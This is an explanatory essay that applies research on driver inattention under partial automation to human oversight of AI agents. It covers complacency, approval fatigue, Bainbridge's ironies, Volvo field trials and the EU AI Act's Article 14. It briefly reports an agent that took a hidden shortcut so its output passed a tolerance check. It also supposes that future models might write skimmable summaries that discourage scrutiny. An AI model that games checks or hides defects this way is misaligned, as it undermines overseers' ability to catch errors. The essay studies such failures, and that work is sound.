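# Lessons from driver distraction under partial automation for human supervision of AI agents

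## What a driver and an agent's user are each asked to supervise

Partial automation, which engineers class as Level 2, steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Both leave a person in charge of a machine that does most of the work and sometimes makes mistakes. In AI, this person is usually called a human in the loop, meaning someone who must watch, approve or be able to stop what an automated system does. Some writers on AI hold that the record of inattentive drivers predicts how well people will supervise agents. How reliable that prediction is depends first on how similar the two jobs are.

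### The driving levels

The level numbers come from SAE, an engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation by who does which part of the driving.

| Level | SAE's name | What the feature does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Warnings and momentary help at most | Drives |
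| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly, steps in unprompted |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving, in limited conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving, in limited conditions | Rides |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does all the driving, everywhere | Rides |

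An automation level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip. The relevant contrast for supervision is between Level 2 and Level 4. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US road-safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

SAE defines these roles by what the design expects of a person, not by what the person actually does. In its example, someone who uses adaptive cruise control and fails to watch the road is still a driver who is neglecting the job, not a passenger.

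Legal responsibility roughly follows a person's role, although SAE's levels are not themselves law. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* offers a rule of thumb, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving", with the caution that the law may define driving more broadly. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, notes that the Level 2 supervisor is often presumed to be at fault for any crash, even one that happens while the automation controls steering and speed. At Level 4, nobody in the car has the job of watching, so the occupants can't be blamed for failing to watch.

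A driver cannot always tell a car's automation level from how it behaves. An advanced Level 2 system may make turns and stop at red lights, and Koopman argues that it can be indistinguishable in practice from a Level 4 robotaxi. It stays at Level 2 because the manufacturer says that a human supervisor is responsible for safety.

### One minute on the motorway

When a driver is travelling at 110 km/h with a Level 2 system switched on, adaptive cruise control holds the speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Lane centring follows the painted lines, so the driver has little to do with their hands and feet.

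The driver still has to watch the traffic as closely as if they were steering, and also has to monitor the car. They have to check that it is holding the lane, that it has detected the lorry that is slowing down, and that the road is still one the system can handle. Engineers call the conditions a feature was built for its operational design domain. The limits of that domain can be vague. Koopman asks how faded road paint can get before the camera can no longer detect it, and how a driver is supposed to know when that has happened.

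A car under Level 2 automation may begin to follow the wrong line where an exit lane splits off and the markings are worn. *Levels of Automation*, by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, says a Level 2 driver must always be ready to take control "with or without warning". The driver must therefore notice the drift, judge that the car will not correct it, and steer or brake. The system disengages as soon as the driver requests it. SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, then requires the driver to perform the whole task immediately, including steering, controlling speed and watching the road. The driver also decides whether to switch the system back on.

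All of this takes time, and at this speed the car travels about 30 metres every second. Koopman says that a driver needs a fraction of a second at best to start responding to a visible problem, and can need tens of seconds if the situation requires thought. A driver who has mentally tuned out may also need tens of seconds to work out what is going on, but a safe drive can turn fatal in much less time.

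### One session with a coding agent

An agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, repeated until the task is done or the agent needs a person's input.

Suppose a developer runs an online shop that sometimes charges customers twice, and asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the problem. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode in which the agent reads the shop's code, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, but doesn't edit the code. The developer can rewrite the plan, send it back or approve it. After approving it, the developer can check each edit by hand or let the agent proceed.

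Suppose the developer chooses to check by hand. In this manual mode, permission prompts require the developer's approval before most actions that change a file, run a command or reach the network. The developer reads a proposed edit to the payment code and approves it, then approves a test run. A test fails, the agent revises its approach, and more prompts follow for steps that weren't in the plan. Finally, the agent returns the changed files with a summary. The developer reads the changes, perhaps tries a purchase, and either accepts the work or sends it back.

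Coding agents differ in which actions need the user's approval. OpenAI's Codex has a preset in which it edits files and runs commands freely inside its working folder and stops for approval only to edit outside the folder or use the network. Claude Code now asks for approval less often by default on most plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have, since August 2026, started in a mode where an automatic check reviews actions in the user's place.

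The developer gave the agent a goal in one sentence and left it to choose the method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes this as delegating discretion as well as action, and locates the danger in the goal-plan-execution gap. The agent may misread the goal when it makes a plan, and may then depart from the plan when it carries it out. Even after approving a sensible plan, the developer therefore has to keep asking whether the work still serves the original request, whereas the driver knows at every moment what good driving would look like.

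### Approving, watching and reviewing

The coding session involved three kinds of supervision: approving each action, watching the agent and interrupting it, and reviewing the finished result. Watching and interrupting most resembles driving.

When a user approves each action, the agent stops and shows a question on the screen. Nothing further happens until the user answers, so the user has no deadline and no separate signal to notice, but can still fail to take in what the question means. A Level 2 driver gets no such pause, because the car does not stop before each bend to ask for approval.

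A user who supervises by watching lets the agent run on its own, follows its log, and steps in if the work goes off course. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats this as a distinct way of supervising. Like a driver, the user has to notice, unprompted and in time, that something has gone wrong. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is useless to a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. The two tasks still differ, because an agent sometimes stops on its own to ask the user a question, and the user, unlike a driver, can walk away without breaking traffic law.

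Drivers have no real equivalent of reviewing an agent's finished work, because inspecting a completed journey cannot prevent a crash on it. Such review is more like the work of an editor or a quality inspector. Its typical danger is the silent defect, an error that no failed test or warning reveals. Passi and Singh describe one from a computational biology laboratory. Researchers gave an agent data on how fruit flies moved with a small light on and off, expecting it to compute averages for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, the agent used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the final figures fell within the permitted tolerance and the output passed. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the figures.

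"Human in the loop" covers all of this, which is one reason arguments about it shift between meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several lineages that have since merged. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human must authorise a consequential act, and in machine learning, people supply feedback for training. The driver's role fits the aviation lineage, while the role of a user answering prompts fits the weapons one. Evidence from driving therefore applies most directly to users who watch a running agent. Applying it to users who approve prompts or check finished code requires a further argument.

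### Four ways a supervisor fails

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. Even a driver who completely distrusts the car can still experience it in the second hour.

*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its actual risk of failure warrants, usually after it has worked well for a while. It depends more on the system's track record than on how long the driver has been watching, so a rested driver can be complacent in the first minute of a trip. Koopman describes a hypothetical car that is supposed to stop at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, its driver will be ready to brake at every one, but if it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any driver will be ready when it fails to stop at the thousandth. Complacency can also vary by situation, and the same driver may stay alert at exit splits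 because the car has struggled there before.

Complacency is defined by how a person's checking compares with the real risk. Someone who rarely checks a system may be complacent, or may have judged it correctly. An observer can't tell which from behaviour alone, without also knowing how often the system fails and how bad the failures are.

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve permission prompts without reading them after many have proved harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Like complacency, it develops after a good track record, in this case a run of harmless prompts, but repeated clicking adds to it. It is also harder to observe. A complacent driver may look away from the road, which a camera can detect, but a fatigued user still answers every prompt, so the log records that they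 authorised each step.

*Loss of situation awareness* is a gap in what the supervisor knows. Mitchell and colleagues define situation awareness as the perception and comprehension of the relevant states of the environment, and they say it declines as people shift from taking part in a task to passively receiving information about it. A driver can be looking straight at the road and still have no idea what is in the next lane. Similarly, an agent's user may read the fortieth prompt carefully but have forgotten or never noticed that the agent switched to the live customer database at the twelfth. The command then looks fine to the user, who lacks the one fact that would show it is dangerous.

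The distinctions matter because these problems call for different remedies. A rest break should help with the vigilance decrement but do little about complacency. Fewer prompts might ease approval fatigue but leave the user knowing even less about what the agent has been doing.

### The ironies of automation

Koopman, writing about cars, and Mitchell and colleagues, writing about agents, both build on Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial process plants and takes some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator's two general duties are then to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it goes wrong.

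Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to the monitoring and, citing earlier vigilance research, argued that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not effectively monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants had tried to force attention by making operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An agent's permission prompts seem to serve the same purpose as the log and have the same weakness.

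Even with perfect attention, the person monitoring a plant's computer cannot verify certain decisions in real time, because the owners installed the computer to make those decisions better or faster than a person can. The person can judge only whether the decisions look broadly acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That description fits a developer reading an agent's code better than it fits a driver, who can usually see whether the car is in its lane.

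Taking over is no easier. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the ability to recall how the system works. It also takes time to learn what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge describes operators of manual plants who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over in a hurry has no time to do this. The need to take over also usually means that something unusual has happened, so the person needs more skill than average despite having had less recent practice. Bainbridge therefore suggested, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

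Bainbridge thought an operator's unreadiness matters much less where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, because the system can shut itself down. The hard cases are processes that someone has to keep stable while finding out what is wrong, and the paper's example is an aircraft in flight. A car in the middle lane of a motorway is a similar case. A coding agent halted at a prompt usually doesn't need to be kept stable in this way, although one that has already begun to alter a live database may.

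## How driving evidence is used in arguments about overseeing AI

Bainbridge wrote about control rooms that few people ever enter. Partly automated cars have since given the public a familiar version of the same problem, and columnists, engineers and policy researchers now cite drivers when they discuss who should oversee AI. Their argument can be reconstructed like this:

1. People who supervise reliable automation come to pay less attention to it.
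2. Checks on their attention do not restore enough of it.
3. Supervising an AI agent is the same kind of task as supervising a partly automated car.
4. Therefore, a human in the loop gives little protection against an agent's mistakes.

Studies of drivers can confirm or refute the premises about attention and attention checks. The premise that supervising a car is like supervising an AI agent is only partly empirical. Researchers can measure whether agents' users grow less attentive, but calling the two tasks "the same kind" also requires judging which features matter, such as the time available or the chance to undo a mistake. Anyone with good data on agents' users could argue from those data directly, without the comparison.

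Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a fourth premise, that a less attentive supervisor misses most of the mistakes that matter. A driver who sometimes looks away might still catch most of a car's failures, or might miss the few that are fatal. None of the writers below makes the full argument. They supply evidence for different parts of it and disagree more about what to do than about whether attention falls.

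### Writers who start from the car

Sarah O'Connor makes an argument about attention and attention checks in a 2024 Financial Times column, which also ran in The Irish Times as *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*. She quotes Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, who compares automation's effect on attention to that of a sedative. The column's best evidence on attention checks comes from a Volvo test track, where alerts kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, yet almost 30 per cent of the drivers let the car hit an object. These drivers told the researchers they had seen the object coming and had trusted the car to deal with it.

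O'Connor links this to AI only by remarking that other sectors are adopting automated "co-pilots" for everyone from coders to doctors, and offers no evidence about either group. The column's recommendation is about cars. It says drivers should keep steering while the automation gently guides them, at least until it is good enough to take over completely.

In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, an essay for The Atlantic, Raffi Krikorian (2026) explicitly extends the point to AI. He is a former head of Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained drivers to intervene when the car made a mistake. He used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name, first on highways and then, because it worked well, on local roads. He went three years without an accident. Then, as the car was making a turn with his children on board, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and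 the car slowed unexpectedly. Krikorian turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. He had a concussion, and the children were unharmed.

Krikorian had his hands on the wheel, but he says the system had conditioned him to monitor instead of steer, and he had only a fraction of a second to take over. He thinks chatbots condition their users in the same way, so that people who read the output carefully in the first week copy and paste it unread by the third. Unlike a car's failure, which is obvious at once, a chatbot's may go unnoticed until after someone has sent the email or shipped the code.

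The crash is weak evidence for this argument. Krikorian's memory of it is hazy, he does not claim to know what the software was doing, and he did intervene. The facts fit either a lapse of attention or a software fault that no driver could have corrected. The three-week slide is an illustration not based on a study. It also concerns answers that people review afterward, which is closer to checking an agent's finished work than to watching it run.

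The writer Dan Davies applies the driving evidence to office work. DSHR (2026) quotes him in the comments on *The Handoff Problem (Updated)*, a blog post about Tesla and Waymo. Davies argues that if language models replace most managers, the remaining managers will spend their days checking the models' output, and that self-driving cars have shown how hard it is to keep watching a system that is nearly always fine. He asks how many words of business English a manager can check in a day before their mind wanders. He expects companies to exceed that number, because each will believe its own people are exceptional and because people get no warning when their judgement is failing, as they do when their legs are. Davies gives no figure, but his version of the argument is at least testable.

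An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, opens with the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, but says little more about cars. Its main evidence is an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. It also reports successes, including child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. Because oversight works in some settings and fails in others, the article calls for randomised controlled trials of oversight in high-risk applications. It also argues that a system should not be used in its current form if its overseers cannot prevent its biases. The mixed evidence supports this position better than the stronger claim that a human in the loop gives little protection.

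### Other lessons from the same cars

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to NHTSA, also uses evidence from cars to argue about AI, but focuses on how the machines fail. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Cummings argues that self-driving software and language models both work by statistical guessing, so both will fail in ways nobody predicted. One example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. Another is a crash in which a robotaxi from the company Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct readings from its laser sensor.

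These failures can be explained without driver inattention. Cummings warns regulators that carmakers tend to blame people for misuse, and wants agencies to set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits accordingly. The article therefore does not support the premises about attention. It does suggest that the supervisor's job is harder than it looks, because people cannot save their attention for risky moments if nobody knows when those will come.

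Cummings's description of language models is also out of date. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that in 2023 the best system solved under 5 per cent of the real software problems in a test called SWE-bench, while leading systems now solve well over 90 per cent of a human-validated version. Better models weaken arguments based on AI's poor performance, but they strengthen the argument from inattentive drivers, in which a system's reliability makes the people supervising it less attentive.

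*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Tesla, airliners and missile defence as cases of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, including by following its wrong instructions or failing to notice its errors. The Tesla case includes an email from Jon McNeill, then the company's president, who had tested its Autopilot system in 2016. McNeill praised Autopilot and admitted to missing exits while "immersed in emails or calls".

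Their naval case shows that an attentive human supervisor can add errors as well as catch them. The US Navy trains the crews of its AEGIS air-defence system to rely on their own decisions over the machine's. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian ships at the time, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew was engaged and had learned to be sceptical of the system, but it reported a descending military aircraft when AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian one.

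Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, but they call automation bias a tractable problem. They recommend consistent design, regular review of an organisation's own rules, and standards for what users must understand. Their cases are mostly accidents, so they show how supervision fails but not how often it succeeds.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

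Mitchell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on driving evidence. They argue that overseeing an AI system weakens the abilities that oversight requires, and they draw on Bainbridge, Endsley's work on situation awareness and research on how people use AI.

This account extends Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use to the skill of judging an agent's work, because people who delegate get less practice at finding evidence and solving problems. They rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Developers may make this worse if they count approvals as a sign of success. A tired user's quick "yes" then becomes training data, and later models may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny.

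This claim is stronger than the one about drivers. A driver can look up from a phone and usually still knows how to brake, but a programmer who can no longer follow the code will miss the error even with full attention, and no attention check would reveal the problem. The evidence is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of declining skill and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, but for agents they rely partly on developers' own accounts of boredom and detachment. They describe the training loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

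Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These arguments make adaptation look difficult but do not rule it out.

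Others think that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and depend on the same judgement that is declining. A better interface also cannot remove the fatigue of a long session.

The remaining objection is that agents will need no supervision once developers have aligned them, so that they dependably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this and that regulations require oversight now. They also note that alignment training often uses people's ratings, so careless raters could corrupt the process that is supposed to make supervision unnecessary. They acknowledge a shift toward using feedback from other AI models. This worry applies less to such training, but people also have less influence over the result.

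The World Economic Forum article makes much the same argument about the professions. It cites flight-simulator studies in which error rates reached about 55 per cent even though the pilots had the information to catch the mistake. It also raises the question of when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, without writing any, stops noticing strategic omissions.

These arguments do not rely on the comparison with driving. They are not entirely independent support for it, though, because Koopman's account of drivers also builds on Bainbridge.

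### The industry's case for keeping people involved

The self-driving industry's experience has also persuaded some people that humans should stay in the loop. In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy drew on about five years of work on partial autonomy at Tesla. In 2013, a friend at Waymo took him on a half-hour drive around Palo Alto that needed no interventions, and he came away thinking that self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, engineers were still working on it. Karpathy likewise expects impressive demonstrations of AI agents to arrive long before dependable products, and he wants people to stay in the loop in the meantime.

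Karpathy recommends building products with an "autonomy slider". In the code editor Cursor, for example, a user can accept a suggested completion, request a change to one passage or one file, or let an agent work on the whole project. He prefers small changes himself because someone who instantly receives 1,000 new lines of code still has to check them for bugs.

Latent Space's summary of the talk describes Tesla's slider as running from Level 1 to Level 4. That range contains a sharp break, where the person in the car no longer has to watch the road. A coding tool's slider may hide a similar break where the user stops writing code and starts monitoring. Karpathy's history shows that cars needed people for longer than he expected, but not how many errors those people caught.

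Brown (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, compares two ways of using people to oversee automated driving. When a Waymo car reaches a construction zone with unclear signs, it can request help from a remote specialist, who sees live sensor feeds and suggests a course while the car does the driving. Uber's test driver, by contrast, had to notice the software's failures without any prompt. Brown attributes Waymo's better safety record to its disciplined use of people, but the two companies' software also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the human role.

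DSHR uses Waymo to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. In that account, Google lent early self-driving cars to employees for their commutes, filmed some of them climbing into the back seat, and stopped relying on the person in the car to take over in an emergency. The project's successor, Waymo, designed cars that stop somewhere safe and request advice from remote staff. According to DSHR, about 70 of these staff are on duty for roughly 2,000 cars. By April 2026, Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week.

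Brown and DSHR disagree less than their conclusions suggest. With one remote worker for nearly 30 cars, nobody can watch every car all the time, so the arrangement depends on the car detecting when it needs help. An agent that pauses to ask its user a question relies on the same ability. Neither arrangement protects against mistakes the machine makes confidently. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence for having people on call, but little evidence for having them keep watch.

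### Four conclusions from one argument

Writers who accept that supervisors' attention falls still make four different recommendations. Each depends on a further assumption that the driving evidence does not settle.

| Recommendation | Who makes it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Support the supervisor | Mitchell and colleagues; Kahn and colleagues; World Economic Forum | Design, training and practice can preserve enough attention and skill |
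| Replace the supervisor | DSHR, on Waymo's example | The system can handle its own failures or stop safely and ask for help |
| Limit the automation | O'Connor; Cummings; Karpathy; The Parliament Magazine, where oversight fails | Companies and users will accept narrower or slower systems |
| Stop placing the blame on the supervisor | Krikorian | Companies that pay for failures will build safer systems |

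Supporting the developer with the online shop might mean giving them clearer prompts, and replacing their oversight might mean checking each command automatically. Limiting the agent might mean keeping it away from the live customer database. Any of these could change how many bad actions get through. Shifting blame to the agent's maker would help only if the prospect of having to pay led the maker to change the product.

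### What Article 14 requires

European lawmakers mainly chose to support the human supervisor. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies them for the organisation that deploys it.

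Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

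These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a start date of August 2028 for AI inside products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under Article 14, but one that repairs a shop's payment code probably would not.

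The Volvo result raises doubts about the awareness requirement. Mikael Ljung Aust, the Volvo specialist who ran the study, told O'Connor that some drivers keep trusting the car even after reading a clear warning and seeing pictures of the objects it cannot detect. If knowing about a specific blind spot does not change how people behave, knowing about a general human bias seems unlikely to. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

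Much will depend on how regulators test for "effective" oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A company could pass a checklist by showing that its system has a stop button, without showing that anyone presses it in time. Article 14 does not require the kind of trial called for in The Parliament Magazine, or set a minimum share of errors that a supervisor must stop.

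### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the supervisor is often the easiest person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly blame a human operator for the behaviour of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

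Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

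Elish recounts that in 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers approve each automatic lane change by operating the turn signal, much as users approve an AI agent's actions through permission prompts. A record of either kind of approval is limited evidence of fault, because it does not show that the person had the time or information to judge the action.

Not every accident creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and blame fell on its software and manufacturer. Elish points out that the technician could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. By that reasoning, a user may be more likely to be blamed when an agent suddenly deletes a company's database than when an agent has a hidden defect that takes months to discover.

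Krikorian applies Elish's term to his own crash, which an insurance report recorded under his name. He argues that companies that design for complacency should share the cost when their products fail, and cites the Chinese carmaker BYD, which promised in 2025 to pay for damage caused by its self-parking feature. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest calls the assumption that the human can intervene false. It instead proposes changing the law to require developers to demonstrate that their systems are robust, and to require the organisations that deploy them to make human involvement genuine.

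Elish's concept concerns people with limited control, so Krikorian stretches it when he also applies it to a New York lawyer sanctioned in 2023 for citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Krikorian had a fraction of a second to correct a turning car, whereas the lawyer could have looked up the cases before filing.

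## How drivers' attention falls as partial automation proves reliable

The case against relying on human supervisors starts from the claim that people pay less attention to automation once it has worked well for a while. Studies of partly automated cars mostly support this claim, but the best-known ones are small and cannot show that reliability causes the drop in attention.

### From quiet miles to a late takeover

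On a first motorway trip with a Level 2 system, a driver watches the road constantly because they don't yet know what the car will do. The car keeps holding its lane, and each time the driver checks, they find nothing they need to do.

The value of looking at the road depends on the chance of seeing a problem the car won't handle, multiplied by the harm the driver could then prevent. The driver has to estimate that chance from experience. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple statistical rule, estimates the chance of failure on the next attempt as 1/(n + 2) after n successes in a row. By that rule, a driver who has seen the car pass ten exits correctly should estimate a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail at the next one. After 1,000 exits, the estimate falls to 1 in 1,002.

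The car may be no safer at the thousandth exit than at the first, and a crash there would do just as much harm. Even a small chance of failure can therefore justify looking, and a driver who stops looking only because failure is unlikely has become complacent. Judging by how rarely the car fails also treats all exits as alike, so it doesn't prepare the driver for one with worn lane markings.

As watching the road seems less useful, drivers find other activities more attractive. A secondary task is anything a supervisor does besides supervising, such as using a phone at the wheel. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating cues for drivers, cites a literature review that gives three reasons people take up secondary tasks during automated driving: the job has become passive supervision, it is monotonous, and it is boring.

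Drivers tend to start such tasks when they see no threat ahead. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) points out that the longer they look away, the more likely a threat is to appear without their noticing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reports in *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) that looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. A driver looking at a phone also misses the small errors that the car makes and then corrects, and so has less reason to distrust it.

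When the car needs help, the driver must first work out what is happening, which is harder if they have not been steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that steering normally links where a driver looks to what their hands do, and that automation breaks this link. It cites an experiment in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle drove less steadily and came closer to a collision than drivers who had been steering throughout. Reagan and colleagues cite another, in which drivers took up secondary tasks and then did not recover from an unexpected failure, even though the researchers had told them to watch for one.

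### Learning and tiring

Drivers learn to pay less attention as the system proves reliable, and this learning carries over from one drive to the next. The vigilance decrement, by contrast, starts again each time a driver begins watching. A driver who picks up a phone as soon as the system engages has probably learned to trust it. If a driver starts each trip alert but loses focus after forty minutes, the cause is probably fatigue.

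*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic laboratory evidence for complacency. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the routine had missed.

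Both groups had been watching for the same length of time, so tiredness alone cannot explain the gap. However, the constant condition included consistently poor automation, so the comparison shows the effect of unchanging performance more directly than the effect of high reliability. A car that improves but still occasionally surprises its driver might keep that driver more alert than a mediocre car that always behaves the same way.

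The effect also disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. They then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Officially, a Level 2 driver also has only one task, supervising the automation. Picking up a phone adds another, so secondary tasks may be a cause of missed failures as well as a sign of complacency.

### Ten Volvo drivers over four weeks

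IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent camera-equipped cars to volunteers in the Boston area to see whether anything similar happens on real roads. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covers ten people who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centring. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel.

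The best-known result, from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), was originally that drivers were more than twice as likely to disengage from driving after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as they were at the start. The researchers then found errors in how they had coded the Volvo footage, recoded all of it, and raised the figure to more than three times.

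The corrected release also states that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as they had been at the beginning. The 2024 paper, which reanalysed the same ten drivers, gives an odds ratio of 17.4, but for Pilot Assist compared with manual driving in the second fortnight. With Pilot Assist on, the odds of hands-off driving were about 9.6 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first. These ratios are large partly because hands-off driving was so rare at first. It rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent of the time with Pilot Assist on, so drivers still kept at least one hand on the wheel about 94 per cent of the time in the later weeks.

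Disengagement did not rise in the same way with adaptive cruise control alone. This fits the idea that drivers relax most when the car also steers, although the ten drivers used cruise control alone for less than an hour of the highway driving analysed from the second fortnight.

### Which drivers changed

The 2024 paper added 19 drivers, for a total of 29. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, so Reagan and colleagues analysed three groups. Group A, the original ten, drove before either update. Group B drove after the first update, which kept lane centring active in more places, and group C drove after the second, which made the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent.

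Trained analysts reviewed video of highway driving above 25 mph and noted when a driver was handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming, reaching for something or reading. The table shows the percentage of driving time spent on any of these activities, and the hours of Pilot Assist driving on which the figures are based.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
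|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Groups A and B changed over the month, and group C was heavily distracted from the start. The widely quoted figure of more than 30 per cent, from IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), applies only to the nine drivers in group C.

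Most of Group A's rise in distraction was a return from unusual caution to something like normal driving, so the change is less dramatic than "more than three times" suggests. In the first fortnight, these drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, presumably because they were wary of it. By the second fortnight, they were distracted 18.8 per cent of the time with the system and 16.8 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Group B's distraction rose well above its normal level, mainly through eating, grooming and handling objects, while its use of electronics fell.

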